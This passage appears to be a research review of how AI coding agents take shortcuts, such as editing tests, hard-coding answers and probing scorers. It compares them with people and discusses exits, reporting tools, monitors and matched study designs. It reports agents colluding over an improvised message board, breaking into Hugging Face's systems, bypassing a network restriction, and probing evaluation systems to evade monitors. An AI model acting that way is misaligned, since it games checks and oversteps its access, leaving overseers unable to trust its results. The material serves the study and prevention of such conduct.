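Zhong and colleagues then added an exit by telling agents to submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task. Submitting the phrase ended the run. On the conflicting repository tasks, GPT-5's shortcut rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

Ending a run early also removes later chances to take a shortcut. This probably explains little of the fall in shortcuts, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average rate by only five percentage points, though GPT-5 may differ from the average. It seems more likely that the phrase gave agents an honest way to finish the task. Claude Opus 4.1 took most of its shortcuts by editing the tests, so it may have tended to fix the apparent error itself.

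Instructions alone can have an equally large effect on simpler tasks. Zhong and colleagues wrote four versions of the instructions for the conflicting programming problems, all forbidding edits to the tests. The loosest asked for code that followed the description and passed every test, and the next dropped the request to pass. GPT-5 and o3 took shortcuts more than 85% of the time with both. The third asked the agent to point out flawed tests and said that correct code mattered more than passing them. The strictest told the agent to stop, explain the flaw and not shape its code to fit the tests. GPT-5's shortcut rate fell from 92% to 1% across the four versions, but o3 still took shortcuts 33% of the time with the strictest. The wording did not significantly change success on the original, solvable problems.

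On the repository tasks, similar strict wording had prevented few of GPT-5's shortcuts. Instructing the agent to stop had little effect on these tasks until it had a way to stop.

### A reporting tool and a written policy

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a reporting tool and a rule against shortcuts, separately and together. The tasks were the nine defective programming problems from Gabor and colleagues' study, many of which reject some correct programs. Eight models attempted each problem five times in each condition, for 360 runs per condition.

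The tool sent a report to a human reviewer, with the agent's account of the problem, what it had tried and what the reviewer should do. The policy was a document that prohibited editing tests and hard-coding answers. The percentages in the results correspond to these counts:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut | Shortcut rate | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 | 23.6% | No tool |
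| Tool only | 54 | 15.0% | 59 |
| Policy only | 35 | 9.7% | No tool |
| Both | 19 | 5.3% | 95 |

The policy lowered the rate more than the tool did, but the comparison does not fully separate the effect of rules from the effect of exits. The policy condition also gave agents an exit, since its instructions told them not to complete the task if doing so would break the policy. The tool's description included a rule that reporting was "always preferable" to gaming the tests. When agents had both, the instructions also said that reporting did not count as failing to complete the task. Gomez acknowledges that this wording may account for part of the effect.

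The reduction may be slightly exaggerated. Gomez screened 14 models and tested only those with a baseline rate of at least 8%. The baseline rates appear to come from the screening runs, so a model that barely qualified by chance would probably have scored lower if tested again, even without the tool or the policy. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, qualified with four shortcuts in 45 runs. This effect can't explain most of the change, since six of the eight models, including some with much higher baselines, took no shortcuts when they had both the tool and the policy.

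Two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining shortcuts. Gemini 3.5 Flash took shortcuts in 11 of 45 runs with neither measure, 13 with the tool alone, 14 with the policy alone and 8 with both. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. It took shortcuts in 22 runs when given only a short instruction not to reward-hack, an increase that is harder to attribute to chance. Across all eight models, though, that instruction lowered the rate to 16.9%.

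Some of these shortcuts are also open to dispute. Gomez counted any run where the agent changed a test file as a shortcut, even if the agent's own program was correct. That was the case in 70 of the 193 runs with a shortcut. The baseline instructions did not forbid editing the tests, and some agents may have thought they were repairing a faulty checker.

Reporting did not replace honest work. Independent checks found a correct program in 50.6% of runs with neither measure and 52.5% of runs with both. An agent could still submit its program after using the tool, but the abort phrase ended the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in 24 of its 45 runs with both measures, and those runs were longer than its other runs.

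Agents often noticed a problem but did not mention it in their submitted answer. An automated judge found a concern about the tests in the agent's visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of the 1,800 runs, a total that includes runs with the short instruction. The submitted answer mentioned a concern in only 213 runs, mostly in the conditions where the tool's reply had invited a comment. Agents could have written such a note in any condition, so the tool may have helped mainly by showing them that someone wanted to know.

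### Stating which instruction comes first

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicts the task description. They told agents to follow the description and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took no shortcuts in 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. The other five models took shortcuts in 65% to 100% of their runs.

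The researchers then added two sentences of instructions, which they describe as one. In the first, they told agents that the description took priority over a contradictory test, and that they should leave that test failing and explain the conflict. In the second, they told agents that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. No agent took a shortcut in the 280 runs with this addition, and 279 runs ended with a report of the conflict.

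Eighty of those runs came from the two Claude models, which had taken no shortcuts even without the addition. The other five models had taken shortcuts in 88% of the matching earlier runs and took none in 200 runs with the addition, though their true rate could still be nearly 2%. Ozer and Nti added this condition after the main experiment and treat it as exploratory, but chance can't plausibly explain a change this large.

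The addition settled the priority, prohibited the shortcut and offered an exit all at once, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. Testing the addition's second sentence alone would show how much the exit contributes. An evaluator also can't write such an instruction for a conflict that nobody has foreseen.

Warning agents in the instructions that a human auditor would review every file change had a less consistent effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcut rate fell from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%, but the rates for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini barely changed. The pooled effect in the registered experiment was not statistically significant.

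The same study asked models what they would do in hypothetical work dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas but took shortcuts in 86% of its coding runs. Ozer and Nti conclude that a stated refusal does not guarantee compliant behaviour. However, each dilemma listed an honest option beside the shortcut, while the original coding instructions described only what would make the work acceptable. When the instructions also described an acceptable honest outcome, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped taking shortcuts.

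### When agents ignore the exit

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), the instructions gave every agent an exit option, which was to write "ABORT" and explain why if it could not complete the task as specified. The tasks were programming problems from Zhong and colleagues, each with one faulty test. GPT-5.6 Luna took shortcuts in 7% of runs when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, it took shortcuts in 33% of runs (133 of 408) in the first round, when the record was still empty.

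Vaid traced much of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence took shortcuts in 30 of 68 runs, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it. Both groups could abort, but the sentence implied that correct code would be rejected.

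In another experiment, only 2 of 314 agents took shortcuts when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. When the record included a teammate's shortcut labelled as accepted, 94% took one. Adding a note from an honest teammate that had aborted made little difference, with 78 of 84 agents taking the shortcut, compared with 81 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

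Ozer and Nti also told agents that passing all the tests meant acceptance, and kept that statement when they added the text that eliminated shortcuts. Unlike Vaid's abort instruction, the added text said that a report was an acceptable outcome. An exit may work much better if agents know that using it won't count as failure. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so this needs a direct test that gives agents the same exit with and without that assurance.

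### Unsolved tasks in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many managed to exchange messages, which they used to look for ways to cheat.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among those 198. Gomez's summary, that the unsolved tasks made up 93% of what agents discussed, could be taken to mean 93% of messages, but the figure is a share of tasks.

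If the unsolved tasks on the board numbered at most 198 and made up 93% of the total, the total was at most about 213, so the agents discussed no more than about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved. Difficulty may not fully explain this, because OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. An agent that solves its task quickly has less time to look for a board.

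An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. If that applied to all 898 tasks, it would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over 198. Both figures could be right, because an agent might reach the answer by another route and OpenAI's scoring did not check the route. So neither figure is an exact count of the tasks on which p was zero.

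OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task. According to METR, the agent that set up the main message board had already concluded that its own task was impossible. It then asked other agents for ideas. Gomez quotes OpenAI's later review as listing "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns behind the incident. OpenAI now proposes to reward agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

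OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions online. METR, which examined about 1,300 transcripts, thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to generate the expected answers, but wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. If METR is right, the agents were still seeking a passing score after concluding that they could not succeed honestly. They probably would not have taken an exit that scored as failure, but might have taken one that counted as a valid result.

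The incident does not establish the shortcut rate among agents with unsolvable tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many agents with unsolvable tasks did neither.

Two smaller cases from OpenAI's training runs in May are closer to office work. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. A person would have asked for the files, but the agent tried to get around the network restriction. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file asked for it by leaving a note for other agents in a system meant for distributing software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

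### Changed behaviour and changed participation

When an exit becomes available, some workers who would have taken a shortcut may report the problem instead. Others who leave may not have taken a shortcut anyway. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar distinction in experiments on generosity.

In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), Dana, Cain and Dawes gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could instead take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger got nothing and never learned about the game. About a third took the $9. They could have stayed and kept all $10, so they gave up a dollar to avoid either sharing or being seen not to share. Very few left when the stranger would not learn about the game even if they stayed.

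In their 2012 paper *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber studied who opts out of a sharing game. Fewer people shared when they could avoid the game at no cost. Paying people to enter brought more of them back, but mainly those who shared least. The players' average generosity therefore depended on who chose to play, even if nobody's generosity changed.

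Shortcut rates can change in the same way. Suppose a group attempts 100 tasks it can't do, and without an exit takes shortcuts on 40 of them. An exit then becomes available and the group uses it on 30 tasks. All the figures are invented:

| | No exit | Exits replace shortcuts | Exits replace honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Honest failures | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Exits | 0 | 30 | 30 |
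| Shortcut rate, all tasks | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Shortcut rate, leaving out exits | 40% | 14% | 57% |

In the last column, the exit option prevented no shortcuts, so the shortcut rate for all assigned tasks correctly stays at 40%. Leaving out the tasks that workers handed back raises the rate to 57%, which is the figure an employer who records only accepted work would see.

Gomez's counts suggest that both kinds of change occurred. After the tool was added to the policy, shortcuts fell by 16, from 35 to 19, but agents filed 95 reports. If the tool caused no new shortcuts, roughly 79 of those reports came from runs that would have had no shortcut under the policy alone. Chance could have affected these estimates, as could a slight change in the wording of the instructions. They suggest that, once agents had the policy, the tool mainly revealed defects that honest agents would otherwise have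 left unreported.

### Counting exits in a shortcut rate

A comparison of people and agents should keep every assigned task in the denominator and report the exit rate separately. In Gomez's experiment, no run with the tool and the policy had both a report and a shortcut. The shortcut rate was 5.3% across all 360 of these runs but 7.2% across the 265 without a report. With the tool alone, two runs had both a report and a shortcut, and the corresponding rates were 15.0% and 17.3%.

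Studies should record reports and shortcuts separately because a run can contain both, and a report that comes with a shortcut should not count as an exit. In Ozer and Nti's original coding tasks, Kimi K3 took a shortcut in 83 runs and clearly explained the conflict in 70 of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash took a shortcut in all 120 of its runs and never clearly explained the conflict. Kimi's shortcuts still count because its code violated the task description to get the task accepted, but its user could find and fix most of them much more easily.

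Exits also make it harder to estimate shortcut rates separately for attempts that would and would not have succeeded honestly, because those estimates assume that every run ends in an honest success, a shortcut or an honest failure. Suppose p, the success rate with the shortcut closed and no exit, is 50%. When the shortcut and the exit are both available, 42% of runs end in honest success, 10% in a shortcut, 15% in honest failure and 33% in an exit. Shortcuts and exits together then account for 8 percentage points among able attempts, which would have succeeded without the shortcut or the exit, and 35 among unable ones. Shortcuts make up 10 of these 43 points, but we don't know how they divide between the two groups. The shortcut rate could be anywhere from 0% to 16% on able attempts and from 4% to 20% on unable ones.

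For agents, researchers can narrow these ranges by restarting each run from just before the exit, with both the exit and the shortcut removed. Suppose runs making up 6 of the 33 points then succeed honestly. Those exits were unnecessary, so the other 2 of the 8 points must be shortcuts. The shortcut rates are then 4% on able attempts and 16% on unable ones. This assumes that restarting doesn't change how well the agent works. For people, researchers would instead have to compare randomly assigned groups with and without the exit.

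Using an exit should also have about the same downside for both groups, which is harder to arrange. A person may avoid the exit out of worry about pay or reputation, while an agent's choice may depend on how the instructions describe success. Researchers could at least give both groups the same written assurance that a justified report will count as an acceptable result. They could also test each group with and without the exit. If people took fewer shortcuts than agents only when both had an exit, the difference would lie in how the two groups use exits.

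### Needless stopping

An agent that hands back every task takes no shortcuts but also completes no work. Zhong and colleagues found that their abort phrase slightly lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, and they considered this loss small compared with the fall in shortcuts. The other experiments provide less evidence about such losses. In Gomez's study, 153 of 154 reports correctly identified the defect, but agents had the tool only on defective problems. Gomez tested sound problems without it, so the study can't show how often agents would report faults that do not exist. Ozer and Nti's study has a similar limitation because every coding task contained a contradiction.

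Agents also make the opposite mistake of continuing when they should stop. Gomez cites a study by Luo, Wen and Wang of 13 models facing tasks they could not resolve. Most of the models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have.

Whether an exit option is worthwhile depends on how many of the tasks the agent can do. Suppose an agent takes shortcuts on 40% of the tasks it can't do, and with an exit available it hands back 70% of those tasks and 5% of the ones it can do. Suppose also that it would have taken shortcuts on 40% of the infeasible tasks it hands back. If it can do 400 out of 1,000 tasks, the exit prevents 168 shortcuts, and the agent needlessly hands back 20 feasible tasks. If it can do 950, the exit prevents only 14 shortcuts, and the agent needlessly hands back about 48 feasible tasks. With the same hand-back rates, the exit is worthwhile in the second case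 only if a shortcut does several times as much damage as handing back a feasible task.

Scoring can affect whether a worker stops, takes a shortcut or attempts the task honestly. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and a shortcut passes 60% of the time. A worker that maximises its expected score will prefer stopping to the shortcut only if stopping scores more than 0.6, but then it would also stop on tasks it had a 50% chance of solving honestly. If a failed shortcut instead scores −1, while an honest failure still scores 0, the shortcut's expected score drops to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Stopping could then score 0.25, and the worker would still attempt any task it had more than a 25% chance of solving honestly.

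Evaluators could instead give full credit for a correct fault report and none for an incorrect one. This would suit defective tasks, but not sound tasks that are too hard for the worker, because they have no fault to report. For those, the evaluator would have to estimate p to know whether stopping was sensible.

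## Building a capability-matched sample

A *capability-matched sample* is a set of worker-task pairs that researchers choose or weight so that people and agents have the same distribution of honest ability. Each pair is one worker facing one task, such as an accountant with a particular tax return, and each has its own p. Building the sample and using it takes six steps:

1. Fix the question, including which workers and tasks it covers and what will count as a shortcut and as honest success. For example, do analysts invent missing figures more often than a given agent when both have an even chance of finding them all?
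2. Estimate p for each pair, from closed-shortcut runs for agents and from supervised tasks for people.
3. Keep only the range of p that both groups cover.
4. Match the remaining pairs, or weight them, so that both groups have the same distribution of p.
5. Give the workers tasks with the shortcut open, and count shortcuts, exits, honest successes and honest failures separately.
6. Report the shortcut rate for each band of p, such as 40% to 60%, before giving any overall figure.

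Step 3 is necessary because no adjustment can make up for missing data. If an agent has 300 tasks with p below 5% and people have two, two cases are too few to show how people usually behave on such tasks. A statistical model would still produce an adjusted difference by extending the people's trend from easier tasks, but that difference would be a guess. It is better to leave the 300 tasks out of the comparison and publish the agent's rate on them separately.

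Weighting makes the estimated rate less precise, even where the groups overlap. Suppose a company's records contain 1,000 cases from people, of which 50 have a low p, 150 a middle p and 800 a high p, and the researchers want each band to count for a third of the result. The weight of each case is its band's target share divided by the band's actual share, so a low-p case counts 6.7 times and a high-p case only 0.42 times. Because the result relies heavily on 50 cases, it is about as uncertain as an unweighted rate from 322 cases.

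### Why p needs its own runs

Estimating p and the shortcut rate from the same runs can make inability and shortcuts appear linked when they are not, although it costs less than using separate runs.

Suppose an agent attempts each of many tasks five times with the shortcut open. On every task, each run has a 50% chance of ending in honest success, 20% in a shortcut and 30% in honest failure. A researcher puts tasks with at most two honest successes in a low band and the rest in a high band. The shortcut rate will average 27.5% in the low band and 12.5% in the high band, although only chance separates them. A run that ends in a shortcut can't also count as an honest success, so tasks that happen to have more shortcuts tend to land in the low band. If the researcher had instead sorted the tasks by honest successes in separate runs with the shortcut closed, both bands would have had a shortcut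 rate of about 20%.

Separate runs remove this false link, but the estimates of p can still be too noisy for matching. Suppose 80% of the people's pairs have a true p of 80% and the rest have a true p of 20%, while the agents' proportions are reversed. The researcher estimates each p from four closed attempts (four similar supervised tasks, for a person) and matches the pairs with exactly two successes. These pairs all have an estimated p of 50%, but their true p averages 68% for people and 32% for agents, because most of the people's pairs have a true p of 80% and most of the agents' have a true p of 20%.

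If both groups take shortcuts on 5% of tasks when p is 80% and on 30% when p is 20%, sorting errors alone will give the matched people a shortcut rate of 10% and the matched agents a rate of 25%.

More closed attempts would reduce these errors. Researchers can also move each estimate towards the average for its own group. In this example, that would raise the estimate for people from 50% to 68% and lower the estimate for agents from 50% to 32%. The most direct check is to give both groups new closed tasks after the matching. In this example, people would succeed about twice as often as agents, which would show that the match had failed.

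Unlike the maze tournament, a school experiment by Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2022) measured ability before anyone could cheat. *Dataset of the effect of difficulty messaging on academic cheating* describes a maths test for 201 pupils in eastern China. The researchers secretly photographed the completed papers, and two weeks later they had the pupils mark their own papers with an answer key. More than half (54%) raised their scores. True scores were only weakly correlated with cheating in all three groups of pupils (−0.15 to 0.17). But the test had no pass mark, so a low score did not mean that a pupil had missed a target. The pupils also cheated on the same paper that measured their ability, a problem that a separate test would have avoided.

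### Four designs

Researchers can give people and agents the same distribution of p in at least four ways:

| Design | How it equalises p | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight existing records | Estimates p afterwards and weights the cases | Records often lack what is needed to estimate p |
| Pair people and agents at equal p | Measures p first and selects pairs that agree | The paired tasks may differ in other ways |
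| Tune the difficulty | Adjusts each worker's tasks until successes reach a set rate | It takes many attempts, and people learn and tire |
| Give everyone impossible tasks | Makes p zero for all | Workers may notice, and the results cover only p = 0 |

Reweighting takes the least effort because the work has already been done. But an ordinary record of passes and failures can greatly overstate honest ability. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues audited 1,518 runs of AI agents on hacking exercises. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and some models' scores were up to five times too high. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of such exercises, had found cheating in only 0.3% to 3.4% of runs. They recommend reporting a "solve rate" that counts only clean passes. Like METR's standard treatment of cheating runs, this can understate p. Records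 of human work are also incomplete, because employers rarely note how often someone would have failed under supervision.

Pairing tasks at equal p requires new measurements but works with ordinary, sound tasks, and the two tasks in a pair can differ. Using one set of tasks for both groups makes the shortcuts more similar but restricts the choice of tasks. If people can do most of the tasks and agents can't, the tasks with equal p will be those unusually hard for people or unusually easy for agents. Many of these might involve long, tedious checking, and people may cut corners on them out of boredom.

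Adjusting the difficulty removes the need to search for pairs that already match. A simple rule is to make the next task harder after a success and easier after a failure, which keeps the worker near a 50% success rate. Making it harder only after two successes in a row keeps the rate near 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half. The games that Roth and colleagues built would suit this method, because experimenters can change the number of guesses, disks or shuffles. But the ten runs they used at each setting would be too few, since five wins in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

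Researchers have to tune the difficulty with the shortcut closed, or a worker who cheats will keep getting harder tasks. People may also fail on purpose to get easier tasks later, so the researchers should pay for each success during tuning. An agent held at a 50% success rate may have a task ten times as long as a person's, which gives it more time to come across a shortcut.

Impossible tasks need no estimate of p, and programmers could attempt the contradictory tasks that Zhong and colleagues gave to agents. But the contradictions are easy to see, so an agent or a programmer might assume the task is broken and openly fix the test, which isn't cheating. *CheatBench*, published in September 2026, avoids obviously impossible tasks because they can leave agents unsure what the user wants.

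Some of the benchmark's tasks are still impossible. In its jigsaw task, an agent has to count 900 to 1,100 pieces by eye, without running code. The checker rejects the correct count and accepts only an eight-digit number planted in a hidden file, so p is zero, but the agent can't tell that from the instructions. Six of the nine agents cheated in every run, though cheating here includes using code to help count the pieces. Because all six have a 100% cheating rate, the task can't show which of them is most inclined to cheat.

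Hiding the impossibility also means that an agent that counts correctly is told it is wrong, and it may start to distrust the checker. Runs in which agents suspected that the benchmark was testing their honesty had a cheating rate of 74.6%, compared with 62.3% for the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the researchers did not assign it at random and an obvious clue could lead to both suspicion and cheating.

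Another of the benchmark's tasks may be a better model for comparing agents with people. The solver must find the two prime factors of a number of about 16 digits within an hour and without code. The task is sound, since the checker accepts the right answer, but a person working by hand would have almost no chance of finding it. If closed runs confirmed that agents had almost no chance either, researchers could compare the two groups at a p near zero without contradictory tests or false verdicts.

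### What else has to be equal

Two workers with the same p can still be in very different situations. Researchers also have to equalise the conditions below, some of which they can match only in part:

| Condition | What researchers can equalise | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text, including how hard it says the task is | What each worker takes for granted |
| Access | Files, software and reference material | People's phones, contacts and memory |
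| Stakes | The scoring rule | What a reward or a bad result means to the worker |
| Time | Limits that give the same p | How much a worker can try within the limit |
| Visible shortcuts | The same clue in the same place | Skill at noticing it |
| Exits | The same option, with the same assurance | Worry about reputation |
| Detection | The same logs and definitions | What people do out of view |

The stated difficulty of a task affects cheating even when the real difficulty does not change. Zhao and colleagues gave all the pupils the same test, and the cheating rate was 62% in classes told it was easy, 58% in classes told it was hard and 41% in classes told it was at grade level. A study that told people their task was routine and told agents that it was very hard could therefore find a difference in shortcut rates even between workers with the same p.

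Changing the instructions can also change which shortcuts workers take. In Kouremetis and colleagues' audit, a standard warning against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 18.6%, and a severe one lowered it to 8.5%. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, so a monitor that looked only for web searches would exaggerate the improvement. In Prasad and colleagues' data-modelling tasks, the average cheating rate stayed above 50% even when the instructions told agents not to cheat, so researchers can't assume that a warning will have the same effect on every kind of task.

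Measured shortcut rates can differ between people and agents just because shortcuts are easier to detect in one group's work. Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. Suppose people do the short problems, agents do the repository tasks, and both take shortcuts 20% of the time. If the monitors performed as well on people's work and raised no false alarms, the measured rates would be about 17.5% for people and 11% for agents. Planting shortcuts that a program can detect avoids most of this problem.

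Equal time limits are of limited use because an agent can read far more text in an hour than a person can, but may get fewer attempts at a slow laboratory simulation. Since p already takes the limit into account, researchers should choose limits that equalise p and report them. Limits can also differ among agents in the same study. *CheatBench* gave Claude Fable 5.1 an hour for each jigsaw and most other agents half an hour, although the instructions said there was no time limit.

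*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, covers much of what readers would need to know: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. A study of shortcuts should also report the pay, the exit options, and the share of shortcuts its monitors are likely to miss.

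### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the true shortcut rates in one band of p are a for people and b for agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

cases. For rates of 10% and 20%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 in each group. Telling 10% from 40% takes only about 30, while telling 5% from 10% takes more than 400. A study with several bands needs these numbers in each one.

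The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Repeated runs of one task are not, because the task may have an unusually tempting shortcut. If there are m runs per task and the correlation between them is r, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With an r of 0.3, which is an invented but plausible value, the requirement for telling 10% from 20% becomes:

| Runs per task | Runs needed per group | Different tasks needed |
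|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 260 | 130 |
| 5 | 440 | 88 |
| 10 | 740 | 74 |

The sample will need at least 60 different tasks, however many times an agent repeats each one. Agent runs are easy to add, but after the first few, more runs are a poor substitute for more tasks.

People who share a setting can resemble one another too. Zhao and colleagues assigned whole classes to one of three descriptions of the test, with only two classes of about 33 pupils for each description. If every pupil is treated as independent, the 21-point difference between "easy" and "grade level" has a margin of error of about 17 points. With a correlation of just 0.05 between classmates, the margin grows to about 27 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

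### A small study worked through

Suppose the analysts and an agent have the same job of looking up forty companies, with a 45-minute limit on each task. The manager needs all forty rows, but the submission system checks only the first thirty and accepts the sheet if they are right. Both the analysts and the agent can read this in the instructions. The shortcut is to invent figures for the last ten rows. The system logs every look-up, so a program can flag a row that has a wrong figure and no look-up, without judging intent. Workers can also mark a row as "not found", which the instructions allow if the gap is justified.

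In the closed version, the system checks all forty rows. Researchers can make a task harder by removing more companies from the database, so the worker has to find their figures in annual reports. They generate enough tasks that no two analysts and no two open agent runs share a task.

The researchers first give each of 250 analysts six closed tasks and use the results to predict p on new ones. They run the agent ten times on the closed version of each of its tasks. Then 200 analysts do one open task in each of three bands of predicted p, and the agent does 200 open runs in each band. To check the match, the other 50 analysts do closed tasks in all three bands, and the agent does 50 fresh closed runs in each. With so few closed tasks, this check would detect only mismatches of about 20 percentage points or more.

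Suppose the open tasks produce these shortcuts:

| Predicted p | Analysts | Agent | Agent minus analysts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 35% | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 points (2 to 18) |
| 35% to 65% | 24 of 200 (12%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 3 points (−4 to 10) |
| 65% to 95% | 10 of 200 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | −2 points (−6 to 2) |

The agent takes more shortcuts than people do when honest success is unlikely, but the study doesn't show which group takes more in the other two bands. If the true rates in the top band were 5% and 3%, confirming the difference would take about 1,500 cases per group.

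The overall shortcut rate depends on how the researchers weight the bands. With equal weights, the rates are 12.3% for analysts and 16.0% for the agent. If 10% of the tasks were in the lowest band, 20% in the middle and 70% in the top, as might happen in an office, the rates would be 7.9% and 8.1%. Someone who saw only these last two rates would miss the agent's higher rate on the hardest tasks.

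The weakest part of this study is the prediction of p for individual analysts. A predicted p of 50% on a new task, based only on six earlier tasks, has a range of roughly 17% to 83%. Many analysts will therefore get a task from the wrong band, which makes their shortcut rates look more alike across bands than they are. The agent's predictions, based on ten runs per task, have smaller errors. More supervised tasks would improve the analysts' predictions, as would taking their experience into account.

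Analysts will also have done several similar tasks before they encounter the shortcut, while each agent run starts fresh. Roth and colleagues found that agents with a memory of earlier games often needed several games to find and use a shortcut. Giving the agent notes from six closed tasks would make the comparison fairer, but the researchers would also have to measure its p with those notes.

### The cost and ethics of unworkable tasks

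The analysts' part of this study would take nearly 1,700 hours. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reports paying online participants £9 an hour for a short survey, and at that rate the analysts would cost about £15,000. Experienced analysts would want much more, and at £40 an hour they would cost £67,500, excluding recruitment and supervision.

Another risk of cheap online recruitment is that participants may hand the task to an AI agent. The same paper tested checks against this by running nine agents through a survey that 3,242 people had also taken. In a comparison of people and agents, an undetected case would mean recording an agent's behaviour as a person's. If the rules prohibited AI help, the researchers would also have missed a shortcut.

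Researchers have already given people, including children, tasks they can't do. *Dataset of cheating in childhood* (Wilson, Batool and colleagues, 2024) describes six short tests that 439 children aged four to eleven took by video call. The practice rounds were easy and came in three versions for different ages. The last round was meant to be too hard to pass honestly. In one test, this round asked the child to continue a pattern that made no sense. A light object, such as a tissue box, covered the answer at the bottom of the screen, and the child could move it or peek over it while the adults were away.

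The video recording made cheating easy to identify. Ethics boards at three universities approved the study. Parents gave written consent, the children agreed aloud, and the researchers explained the study to the families afterwards. A child who failed without cheating still received a B and a reminder that there would be more chances to win gold stars.

Failing can have much worse consequences for an adult. An employee who fails an apparently routine task may fear for her job, and one who cheats may lose it if her employer finds out. Researchers should therefore pay by the hour, keep individual results from employers, and explain the study afterwards. Zhao and colleagues took a similar precaution by giving the pupils' teacher only the true scores, so that the school could not tell who had cheated.

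False feedback needs a stronger justification. In a human version of the jigsaw task, researchers would tell people that a correct count was wrong, perhaps several times. They could instead warn everyone that some tasks may have no solution, and put the same sentence in the agents' instructions. Workers might then use the exits more readily, so the results would apply best to workplaces where people know that some assignments are faulty. For most purposes, tasks that are sound but very hard seem preferable, because they need no false feedback.

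### People and machines with the same instructions

No published study seems to have matched people and agents on their ability to do tasks honestly, at levels where honest work often fails. The closest large comparison is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting ten die rolls on their behalf, and higher reports earned them more money. Each wrote one set of instructions for a person and one for a chatbot. The researchers gave these sets to 975 other people and to GPT-4, without revealing whether each was meant for a person or a chatbot. Each of the 975 people handled four sets, so about five people handled each set, and GPT-4 responded to each set five times.

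In a second version, the agents reported the writer's income from a small job. The writer owed a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross, and could keep more by declaring less. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives these rates of compliance with requests to cheat as much as possible:

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
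| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests for die rolls, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. These models date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was ending the request with a sentence that prohibited misreporting.

Köbis and colleagues matched the instructions, the die rolls and, roughly, the number of answers per text. They also matched honest ability, but only because the task was easy. The rolls appeared on the screen, so nearly anyone could report them correctly, and p was close to one for both groups. The stakes differed because people could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the writer intended, so refusing to cheat cost them money, while the models were not paid.

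The experiment also measures compliance with requests to cheat rather than shortcut-taking. The cheating agents did what the writer asked, whereas a worker who takes a shortcut departs from the task's rules or purpose. An agent that followed every instruction would comply with every request to cheat but would never take a shortcut its instructions prohibited. The 93% figure therefore does not show how often GPT-4 would take shortcuts on a task it could not do.

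More relevant here are the figures for honest requests, which people and GPT-4 both followed in over 96% of cases, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. So both rarely misreported when honest work was easy and the instructions asked for it. But the people also earned their bonus by reporting honestly in those cases, so they had little reason to cheat.

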